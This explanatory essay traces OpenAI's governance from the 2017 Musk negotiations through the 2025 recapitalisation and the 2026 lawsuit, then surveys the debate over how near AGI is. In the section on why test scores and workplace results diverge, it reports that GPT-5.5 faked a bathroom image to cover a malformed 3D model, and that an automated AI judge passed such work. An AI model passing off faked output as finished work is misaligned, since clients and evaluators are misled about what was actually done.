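Musk wanted between 50 and 60 percent of the shares, and Brockman thought he would not change his mind. On 13 September Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He would appoint four directors, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats. New investors and independent members would then join until the board had about 16 seats, which would reduce Musk's share to about a quarter.

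It is doubtful that Musk's control would have ended. His appointees would have held four of the seven seats, and under his terms a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. Any two directors could therefore have stopped the board from growing, and Musk's appointees could have kept their majority indefinitely. Musk did not expect this, because in his experience boards of sensible people almost never fought over a single vote.

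A week later Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that the structure gave him "a path where you end up with unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want such control, but he had also insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. They feared that he would hold on to power as AGI came closer, whatever he intended in 2017. Musk had told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed because they thought a company on its way to AGI would matter much more than any individual in it.

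They also had doubts about Altman. They asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and said they had not been able to fully trust his judgement during the talks. They admitted that the prospect of making money within a few years had led them to neglect the question of control.

Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. Within two days the others had all agreed to continue as a nonprofit. Sutskever and Brockman had an interest in the outcome, since they were also negotiating their own shares, but they knew they could lose their largest donor by sending the letter. The letter is therefore fairly good evidence that they meant what they said about an "AGI dictatorship".

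### Looking for another source of money

The nonprofit still needed money. Sutskever and Brockman believed a determined effort could raise hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, but Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. In January 2018 they were considering an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public. OpenAI's safety staff worried about the consequences, and Musk refused to support it because he expected "a massive loss of credibility". Brockman reported that wealthy people who took AGI seriously were somewhat interested in donating and very interested in investing.

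On 31 January, Karpathy, by then at Tesla, described the options to Musk. He thought a for-profit OpenAI would probably attract a lot of investment, but building a product would distract it from research. Its investors also "might exert too much pressure in the wrong directions". He preferred to attach OpenAI to Tesla, which could pay for the research by selling self-driving cars in two or three years. Musk agreed that this was the only path with any hope of matching Google.

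Musk's co-founders rejected the idea. Because Musk ran Tesla, it would have brought back the problem of the previous autumn. Sutskever and Brockman had also already pointed out that Tesla's duty to its shareholders did not match OpenAI's mission. Musk left the board in February 2018. That December, he gave OpenAI a 0 percent chance of being relevant beside Google and wrote that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

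Musk's 0 percent looks foolish in hindsight, but it applied only "without a dramatic change in execution and resources", and OpenAI made that change within a few months. He was right that donations of a few hundred million dollars would not have been enough.

### How capped profit worked

Altman's solution was to sell investors a share of the profits, up to a limit. In March 2018, according to Musk's adviser Shivon Zilis, Altman had in mind a limit of 50 times the money invested. A year later he sent Musk the draft announcement of OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company in which the first investors could receive up to 100 times their investment. OpenAI expected to set lower limits in later rounds. Anything above the limits would belong to the original nonprofit.

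An investor who put $10 million into the first round, for example, could receive at most 100 times that, or $1 billion. If the investment would otherwise have earned $400 million, the investor kept all of it. If it would have earned $5 billion, the nonprofit received the $4 billion above the cap.

So the cap made no difference in any ordinary outcome. To reach it in ten years, an investment has to grow by about 58 percent every year, and very few do. Critics could fairly say that investors had nearly the same reasons to press for profit as in any start-up. But the founders designed the cap for the extraordinary case. They expected a company that built AGI to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed its investors and staff, and they wanted the surplus to go to the world.

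The draft also describes several protections against investor control:

- The nonprofit's board controlled the company.
- The company's first legal duty was to the aims of the Charter, and every investor and employee signed an agreement that this duty came first, even if it cost them some or all of their stake.
- Only a minority of the board could own a financial stake.
- Directors with a stake could not vote where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, for instance on payouts.

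Altman told Musk that investors understood they "should never expect a profit". In October 2022, when Musk complained that OpenAI's $20 billion valuation was "a bait and switch", Altman wrote that he had seen no other way to raise enough capital and still give AGI to humanity. He added that the board could cancel all equity if safety required it.

That power was formally enormous, but if the board had used it, OpenAI would have found it very hard to raise money again, which it needed to do every year or two. The protections were therefore most credible for a single final decision, made once OpenAI had AGI and no longer needed investors.

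### Microsoft and the AGI clause

Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019 and had committed about $13 billion by 2023. In return it received a share of the profits and a licence to use OpenAI's technology. Unusually, the licence covered only technology that fell short of AGI, and the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, according to OpenAI's website.

The exception followed the same logic as the cap. Microsoft could sell chatbots and coding assistants, but a machine that could do most of the world's paid work would stay with the nonprofit. The board could end its largest investor's rights to all later systems by declaring that OpenAI had built AGI, but it would be applying the Charter's definition, which has no agreed test. Declaring AGI early would look like an attempt to escape a contract, and declaring it late would give Microsoft the technology the clause was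 supposed to withhold.

In December 2024 The Information reported that the two companies had privately agreed on a financial definition of AGI the year before. OpenAI would reach it by developing systems capable of earning the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This definition is easier to apply than the Charter's, but it depends on potential profit rather than ability. A system that was very good at selling advertisements might qualify, while one capable of brilliant scientific work might not if OpenAI gave it away. The definition also delayed the exception for AGI until those investors could expect to receive everything the cap allowed.

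### November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. Four of its six members voted for the dismissal: Sutskever, the policy researcher Helen Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora. They announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. Brockman lost his position as chairman and resigned the same day.

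The directors had the legal right to do this, and no court overturned their decision, but they lost within four days under pressure from Microsoft and OpenAI's employees. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it and said he regretted his part in the decision. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board, with D'Angelo the only director kept from the old one.

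The staff's ability to leave turned out to matter more than a majority of the board, although Sutskever had told Musk in 2017 that the ability to leave would count for little once the company was on its way to AGI. The staff could go to Microsoft, which had the computers and a licence to the existing models. Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher that Microsoft had all the rights it needed to carry on if OpenAI disappeared. Many employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back, since they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

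The nonprofit could have stood by its decision, but it might then have controlled a company with hardly any staff. According to The New York Times, Toner told OpenAI's executives that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. That follows from the Charter if the company had become dangerous. But it would not persuade anyone who thought the directors were wrong about the danger or did not know what it was, and the directors never explained their decision to the staff in any detail.

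People involved have since drawn opposite conclusions. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and its March 2024 summary of the findings attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust. According to the summary, the old board had acted within its powers, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and the directors had not been worried about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of development. On this account, a few directors made a hasty decision about Altman, and OpenAI's mission was not at stake.

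Toner said in an interview that May that Altman had withheld information for years and had given the board inaccurate accounts of OpenAI's safety processes. She said the directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Sutskever later testified in Musk's lawsuit that he had given the other directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Toner and McCauley concluded in The Economist that a company's own governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and that governments must regulate AI.

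The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A board can supervise a laboratory only if the chief executive tells it the truth, so a complaint about candour is also a complaint about safety, even if no particular product was dangerous. But the founders had designed the structure so that a board could stop a dangerous system that investors wanted to sell, and the crisis was a poor test of that. A board that issued a clear warning and published its evidence might have kept the support of much of the staff. The crisis did show that the board could not rely on its legal powers alone.

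### The recapitalisation of October 2025

After the crisis OpenAI needed much more money, and investors began to put conditions on its structure. Those who invested $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert to a more ordinary company within two years. In December OpenAI proposed a conversion in which the nonprofit would receive shares and run charitable projects while the company ran OpenAI's operations. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities there, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all.

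OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. A public benefit corporation, or PBC, has ordinary shareholders, but its directors must balance the shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The Foundation remained in control, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It received about 26 percent of the shares and Microsoft about 27 percent, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) and an earlier headline on the same site. Employees and other investors held the rest.

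OpenAI removed the profit caps. Altman had said in May that they made sense when a single AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many good AGI companies. The Foundation gave up its claim to all returns above the caps and received a fixed share of total returns instead.

A simplified calculation shows what the nonprofit gained and lost. Let V be all the money OpenAI ever returns to its owners, and C the sum of the investors' caps. Under the old structure, the nonprofit would receive V − C, or nothing if V is smaller than C. With 26 percent of the shares, it receives 0.26 × V. The two amounts are equal when V is about 1.35 times C. The table assumes, for illustration, that C is $1 trillion.

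| Total returns (V) | Nonprofit's part with caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% of shares |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | $0 | $0.13 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $20 trillion | $19 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

The Foundation therefore does better than before if OpenAI becomes merely a very successful company, but much worse if it builds AGI and earns the returns the founders imagined in 2019, because most of the surplus would now go to private shareholders. The Foundation also received a right to additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would make up for some of the loss. Altman's argument about competition also matters, because returns of $20 trillion are less likely if five companies sell similar systems.

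Control no longer depended on owning most of the company. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, set out the conditions on which she would not object:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission and must disregard the shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety and security committee of the Foundation can require changes to a system or stop its release.
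- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must give the attorney general notice of important changes to its governance.

Some of these conditions go further than the release rule that Altman proposed in 2015. They also give the public a kind of representative, since an attorney general can sue a charity that abandons its purpose. The condition about separate directors concerns the weakest part of the arrangement. When the change took effect, every director of the Foundation except Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, also sat on the company's board, so almost the same people were supervising the company and being supervised.

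Microsoft's AGI clause also changed. OpenAI's board could no longer decide alone that the company had reached AGI, because an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. A declaration would also have less effect on Microsoft, which kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. Once verified, it would still end Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to confidential research methods, though that access would end in 2030 in any case.

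In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft amended their agreement again. OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of its technological progress. By then, the clause that had originally reserved AGI for humanity had very little effect.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued in August 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a private fortune. His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over the building and sells the Picassos. Molo questioned Brockman about an old journal entry that described starting a for-profit company and cutting Musk out as "morally bankrupt". OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had wanted control for himself and sued only after founding a competitor. They also said OpenAI had never made a binding promise to remain purely a nonprofit, and that it needed a commercial structure to pay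 for the research, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026).

On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-member jury in Oakland took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, so it did not decide any of this. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains that the jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding.

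The case depended on when the alleged harm took place. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports that the cut-off dates for Musk's three claims were August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022. He had sued too late over any harm before those dates. OpenAI pointed out that Musk's direct donations had ended in 2017 and that the for-profit company dated from 2019. Musk replied that the breach was complete, or visible to him, only in 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion and, he claimed, OpenAI removed its profit caps. The judge had twice refused to dismiss the case on this ground because the facts were in dispute, so she left the question to the jury.

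OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the verdict "a substantive one" and said it confirmed that Musk was trying to sabotage a competitor. But the jury's finding that Musk sued too late doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke its promises. At most, it suggests that Musk could have known about OpenAI's commercial turn years before he sued, which fits the emails. He received the draft announcement of OpenAI's capped-profit structure in March 2019, five days before it became public, and replied on the day of publication only to ask that OpenAI make clear he had no financial interest in it.

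Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, because the ruling would create "a precedent to loot charities". His company xAI had a separate case in the same court that summer over the alleged theft of trade secrets about data centres.

### What the Foundation owns and spends

A tax filing obtained by The New York Times and described by Slashdot valued the Foundation's holdings at $167 billion at the end of 2025, with $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. The Foundation had begun the year with about $14 million on hand. Its new holdings made it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation.

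The OpenAI Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, or 0.025% of its assets. By December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in grants within eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

Even $1 billion is only 0.6 percent of the OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion in assets. American law requires private foundations to distribute about 5 percent of their assets a year, which would be more than $8 billion here, but the OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation. It also has a practical reason for giving less, because nearly all its wealth is in shares that aren't publicly traded and are hard to turn into cash for grants. At the recapitalisation it promised to spend $25 billion on health and on protection against AI's risks, but it set no deadline.

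The OpenAI Foundation now has programmes to cure diseases, to reduce AI's risks through technical work ("AI resilience") and to help charities and communities use AI. On 9 September 2026 it announced that Paul Christiano, who once led research on aligning language models at OpenAI, had joined its board. Delaware's attorney general had required the foundation to have, by late October, a second director who does not sit on the company's board, and Christiano could fill that role if he stays off the company's board.

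### Whether the structure failed

The case that the attempt failed rests largely on protections that OpenAI promised and later gave up. The cap on profits is gone. Microsoft can now use models built after AGI. The board dismissed a chief executive it did not trust and had to take him back within five days. Each time, OpenAI needed something only investors or staff could supply, and changed the rules to get it. Karpathy had warned about this kind of pressure in January 2018, before OpenAI had any investors.

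The next source of pressure may be the stock market. OpenAI filed confidentially for a public listing on 8 June 2026. Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion* quotes a company statement saying that it had not decided on the timing and that some things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company". OpenAI was also talking to the Trump administration about selling the government a stake, which resembles the last stage of Brockman's 2017 plan. A listing would let the Foundation sell shares to fund grants, but it would also give the company thousands of shareholders who never signed an agreement that the Charter comes first.

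OpenAI's defenders first point to the cost of building AGI. OpenAI has raised more than $185 billion since its founding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI's IPO plans mean for the future* (2026), or about 1,400 times what the nonprofit collected in donations up to 2021. It was on course to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, according to a report by The Information cited in CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). No charity has ever raised money on that scale. The defenders argue that a pure nonprofit would have kept its principles but had no influence on AGI, because Google or someone else would have built it.

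They can add that the nonprofit kept its most important power, choosing directors, and that OpenAI no longer depends on one rich backer. In 2017, when the founders hoped to raise between $200 million and $1 billion, Musk asked for more than half the company. At the end of 2026 OpenAI was seeking $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Denar.mk's *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари*, so an investor who provided all of it would own about 1.6 percent.

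This is a strong argument that OpenAI could not have stayed among the leaders as a nonprofit, but a weaker one that the mission survived, because it assumes that OpenAI had to be among the leaders to serve humanity. The founders made the same assumption in 2015, before they knew what staying among the leaders would require. The Foundation's right to choose directors also doesn't prove that it controls the company. The old board had that right too, but after it fired Altman because it distrusted him, five of its six members, including Altman and Brockman, were off the board within days, and Altman was soon back in charge.

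## 2019–2026: the dispute over whether AGI can be reached soon

OpenAI's leaders reorganised the company to pay for AGI, which made sense only if AGI was near enough to be worth the expense. Many researchers doubted it was. Some argued that language models learn the wrong things, however large they get. One group claimed to have proved that training a machine on examples cannot feasibly produce a human-like mind.

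### Skill and the ability to learn

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that testing a program's skill is not enough to measure its intelligence. With enough training data, a developer can give a program almost any skill, so a high score reveals little about how it would cope with something new. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Two students might get the same mark in a French exam after one has studied for a month and the other for ten years. The exam measures their skill, but Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently each had learned. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary on his work, quotes him as calling intelligence "a process" and skill its output.

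A system could overcome this objection by learning unfamiliar tasks as quickly as people do. Chollet made a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to test for this ability. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles easy, and memorising old ones helps little because the rules differ from puzzle to puzzle.

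Language models did very badly on the ARC tests for five years. Then, in December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing power. ARC Prize, the organisation that now runs the tests, released a harder version in 2025. The best competition entry that year scored 24 percent, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026).

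The third version, ARC-AGI-3, appeared in March 2026. It consists of small games without instructions, so players must discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. The best models scored below 1 percent at its release. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defined beating the benchmark in advance as needing no more moves than people do, on average, in games the system had never seen. To get a human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of moves among those who completed each level.

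OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached that standard in September 2026, at least under one of two test conditions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses the older parts of a long game. The difference in scores therefore comes from what information the model retains. People remember what they were thinking a move ago, so the Provider Adapter is arguably the fairer comparison with people. But only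 the Standard harness allows a like-for-like comparison between companies, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it.

With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to still need fewer moves than AI even after AI could finish the games, and it reported that it had been wrong. It still did not call Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

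Astra was much less efficient with money. The run that scored 99.9 percent cost $18,817, while the human players received about $13 per game they tried. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of earlier results, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency. Chollet's supporters can fairly cite Astra's cost, but he objected mainly to how much experience a system needs, and Astra needed less than people did.

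The remaining doubt is whether the games measure general intelligence at all. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warned that Chollet's approach might define AGI too narrowly, around aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. That is a reason to be cautious in interpreting machines' success after Astra, as it was for their earlier failures at the puzzles.

### World models and reliable reasoning

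Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, has argued that a program trained to predict words does not learn how the world works. A person who sees a glass near the edge of a table can picture it falling and move it. LeCun thinks an intelligent machine would likewise need a "world model" to predict the results of its possible actions, and would have to learn that model largely from video and other sensory data.

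He has also argued that a language model's errors accumulate. If each token has a 0.1 percent chance of taking an answer off course, an answer of 1,000 tokens stays on course only 37 percent of the time (0.999^1000). This calculation assumes the model never corrects a mistake. Later models reason at length before they answer and can check their work, so the assumption no longer holds in general.

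The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has a related objection, which *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises. Human thought is compositional. Anyone who understands "Anna pushed Ben" also understands "Ben pushed Anna", because they grasp the parts and how they combine. Marcus argued that learning from data alone faces fundamental limits, and that reliable AI has to combine this kind of structure with what a network learns. The paper cited large networks' persistent difficulty with ARC puzzles as evidence for this view. Six months later, Astra had completed nearly all of ARC-AGI-3.

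The way Astra played also counts against the objection, because it seems to have built a world model, though of a very small world. ARC Prize found that Astra described unfamiliar games in its own compact notation, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves it planned. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game and then a program to predict where the guards would walk.

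Marcus can reply that writing rules and running programs is close to the combination of learning and structure he asked for. This reply has merit because Astra does much more than GPT-3, which only predicted text, and GPT-3's own developers had expected that prediction alone would not be enough. The narrower claim that a language model needs further methods has therefore held up fairly well, but the broader claim that systems built on language models can't form a model of an unfamiliar situation has not.

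LeCun's argument is still strongest for the physical world. Anthropic says its Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, can control robots on tasks it never trained for. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the company showed the model solving a puzzle cube and unscrewing a bottle cap. But Anthropic sells the model and chose the demonstrations itself. A robot that could walk into a stranger's kitchen and cook a meal would be much better evidence.

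### The intractability theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues made the most ambitious objection in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024). They claimed to prove that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". If they are right, any AI system built in the short run would be "at best" a decoy that people mistake for a mind.

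A problem is intractable, roughly speaking, if the time needed to solve it grows exponentially with its size. For a problem of size n = 100, a method that takes n^3 steps needs a million, while one that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30, far too many for any computer.

The theorem concerns a problem called AI-by-Learning. An engineer can draw examples from a distribution D, each consisting of a situation s and a person's behaviour b. From these, the engineer has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that behaves in a human-like way slightly more often than chance. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, restates the condition:

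Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of possible behaviours, B_s is the set acceptable in situation s, and n is the size of the problem. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing. The margin ε(n) can be very small, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. For example, if 10 of 1,000 possible responses are human-like, guessing succeeds 1 percent of the time, and the program has to do only a little better. The engineer's method may also fail often to find such a program.

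The theorem is that even this modest task is intractable. Its proof works by reduction, which means showing that anyone who could solve AI-by-Learning quickly could also solve a problem already known to be hard:

1. The hard problem is called Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies strings of zeros and ones, each with a label of 0 or 1. Either a short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to tell which.
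2. Suppose an engineer has a fast method for AI-by-Learning. The engineer gives it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours".
3. If the method finds a program that beats chance, the labels are predictable. If it keeps failing, they are not.
4. The engineer has now solved Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is supposed to be impossible. So no fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.

Guerzhoy objected that the strings and labels need not resemble human behaviour. D describes what people do in the informal argument, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including one that uses a cryptographic code designed to be impossible to predict. The proof therefore shows that no method can learn every such distribution, which computer scientists already knew, but it does not show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

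He made the point with ImageNet, the photograph collection used in the 2012 contest. Replacing "human behaviour" with "labels for ImageNet pictures" changes nothing in the mathematics, so the proof would also show that no machine can feasibly learn to classify those pictures. But AlexNet learned to classify them. Natural images have a structure that suits some networks very well, and human behaviour has structure too. For example, a player's next chess move nearly always obeys the rules.

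A more careful summary of the result, published in 2024 on the Dutch language-studies site Neerlandistiek, describes learning a model of human cognition as NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Guerzhoy's reply is essentially that engineers do make such assumptions whenever they choose a kind of network.

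Someone might repair the proof by describing human behaviour mathematically and showing that it, too, is hard to learn. For example, one could argue that people can carry out almost any algorithm, including ones whose results nobody can predict from examples. Guerzhoy doubted this argument, because people have small working memories and do long calculations on paper, and the behaviour is easier to learn if the training data include the written steps. He did not claim to have proved that machines can learn human-like cognition.

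Under the 2020 scaling law, a language model with 100 billion parameters typically gives the right next token a probability of 18.7 percent, while a random guess among 50,000 tokens would be right 0.002 percent of the time. This suggests that machines can learn a good deal of human behaviour at sizes that matter in practice, though it doesn't refute a theorem about how difficulty grows with size.

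Even a sound proof would leave much of OpenAI's bet intact, because the theorem is about learning to imitate people from examples of what they do. The Charter requires only that a system outperform people at work, which it could do without thinking as they do. It could also learn in other ways, as OpenAI Five did by playing against itself.

### The length of task that AI can finish

Some researchers measure progress by the length of the tasks AI can complete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made the best-known measure of this kind. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. The model's "time horizon" is how long people take to do the tasks that it completes with a 50% success rate.

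By 2026 the strongest models had reached the limit of what such tests can measure. If the longest tasks in a test take people 20 hours and a model completes 80 percent of them, its horizon must be longer than 20 hours, but the test cannot show whether it is 30 hours or 300. Researchers can add longer tasks, but this is expensive. If they had three people attempt each of 50 tasks lasting 100 hours, they would pay for 15,000 hours of skilled work, more than seven years of full-time work for one person.

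Time horizons also work badly outside software. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* found that models did no worse on freelance jobs that had taken people longer. They couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but took only minutes to finish some jobs that would take a person hours. A 20-hour horizon in programming therefore does not mean that a model can do 20 hours of an architect's work.

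### AI on paid work

The freelance test, the Remote Labor Index, is among the closest available tests of AGI as the Charter defines it, which is in terms of paid work. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, made it with the data company Scale AI. It contains 240 real projects from 23 fields, including architecture, video and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000. Human judges compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and the AI passes if a client would find its work at least as good.

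In October 2025, *Remote Labor Index* (2025) introduced a test of AI agents on freelance projects and reported that the best agents were "near the floor", automating less than 3 percent of them. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 percent. Its successor, Fable 5.2, was at 41.3 percent on 10 November, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 21.3 percent and GPT-6 Astra third with 20.8.

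The best score has doubled about four times in little more than a year. Part of the early rise may come from better equipment, since for the July results the testers gave the models more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second AI agent to criticise the work. But the rise still plainly undermines much of the sceptical argument that the 2.5 percent score in 2025 proved AI could not do real jobs.

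The Center for AI Safety has suggested that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. At the recent pace, the score would reach 100 percent around March 2027, but this is very unlikely because the remaining projects are presumably harder. Models still struggle most when many files must be consistent with one another, as in a set of building plans.

The Charter sets a higher standard than the Remote Labor Index. It requires an AGI to outperform people, while the index also counts equalling them as a success. The Charter also covers "most economically valuable work", and Welingelichte Kringen pointed out that the index leaves out physical work, conversations with clients and jobs that last for months.

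Suppose that work done entirely at a computer makes up a third of all paid work by value, a figure invented for illustration. A system that could do 41 percent of computer work would then cover about 14 percent of paid work. A system that outperformed people at every computer job would still have to outperform them at a quarter of all other paid work, such as nursing, building and driving, to count as AGI under the Charter.

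The evidence from ordinary office work is less favourable to AI than the freelance results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from her employer, the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models that top Epoch's index of AI capabilities. One small organisation's tasks can't represent the economy, but the judges knew well what they needed from the work.

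AI research may be the most important job to watch, because a system that could do it might speed up the arrival of AGI. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5.1 remained "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers", and that external testing by METR was consistent with this. Anthropic's incentives are mixed, because a finding of low risk allows it to release the model, but a seller would not normally invent a modest claim about its own product.

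### Why test scores and workplace results diverge

An AI model can get an almost perfect score on a hard test and still fail at a job, partly because test designers prefer questions with answers a computer can check. A paying client has to open the files, use them and decide whether they are good enough. The Center for AI Safety tried to automate this judgement with a strong AI agent, which it had tuned on earlier models until the agent's scores matched those of human judges. On newer models, the agent passed far too many projects. It passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's, while human judges passed 6.3 percent. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, while the 3D model itself was malformed. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program, and AI agents are weak at that too.

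Jobs also have many parts, and a client may reject the whole job if one part is wrong. If an agent gets each step of a 20-step project right 95 percent of the time, it completes the project without error only 36 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it succeeds 82 percent of the time. This large effect of small improvements may be one reason that scores on the freelance test rose so fast.

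An employee also knows things that are not in the instructions, such as what the boss disliked last month. A test normally includes everything needed to answer it, so it doesn't measure whether a model would pick up such knowledge over weeks on the job. Developers may train models on material very similar to a public test, which raises the score without improving the model as much on other tasks.

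On the other hand, a pass-or-fail test can make AI look less useful than it is. An agent fails if its floor plan has one wrong measurement, even though an architect could correct the plan in minutes. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance site Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. So clients were doing more than handing old jobs to AI, and the share of jobs AI can do alone is a poor guide to how much people use it.

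### An attempt to measure AGI directly

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid the problems of defining AGI by tests or jobs by measuring mental abilities one at a time. They defined AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They chose ten broad abilities using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used account of human intelligence that psychologists developed by finding which test scores tend to rise and fall together. Each ability was worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 would mean AGI.

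| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's most serious weakness was that it could not store new memories. Developers work around this by including a large amount of material in the text a model reads each time, such as all of a program's code. Hendrycks and colleagues called this a "capability contortion", in which a strength in one area hides a weakness in another. They expected the workaround to fail on tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience. Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 when the software preserved its reasoning, which also suggests that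 memory remains a weak point.

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out physical skills and economic value, so a system could score 100 and still fail the Charter's test. They rejected the reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft to define AGI by $100 billion in profit, arguing that an iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent.

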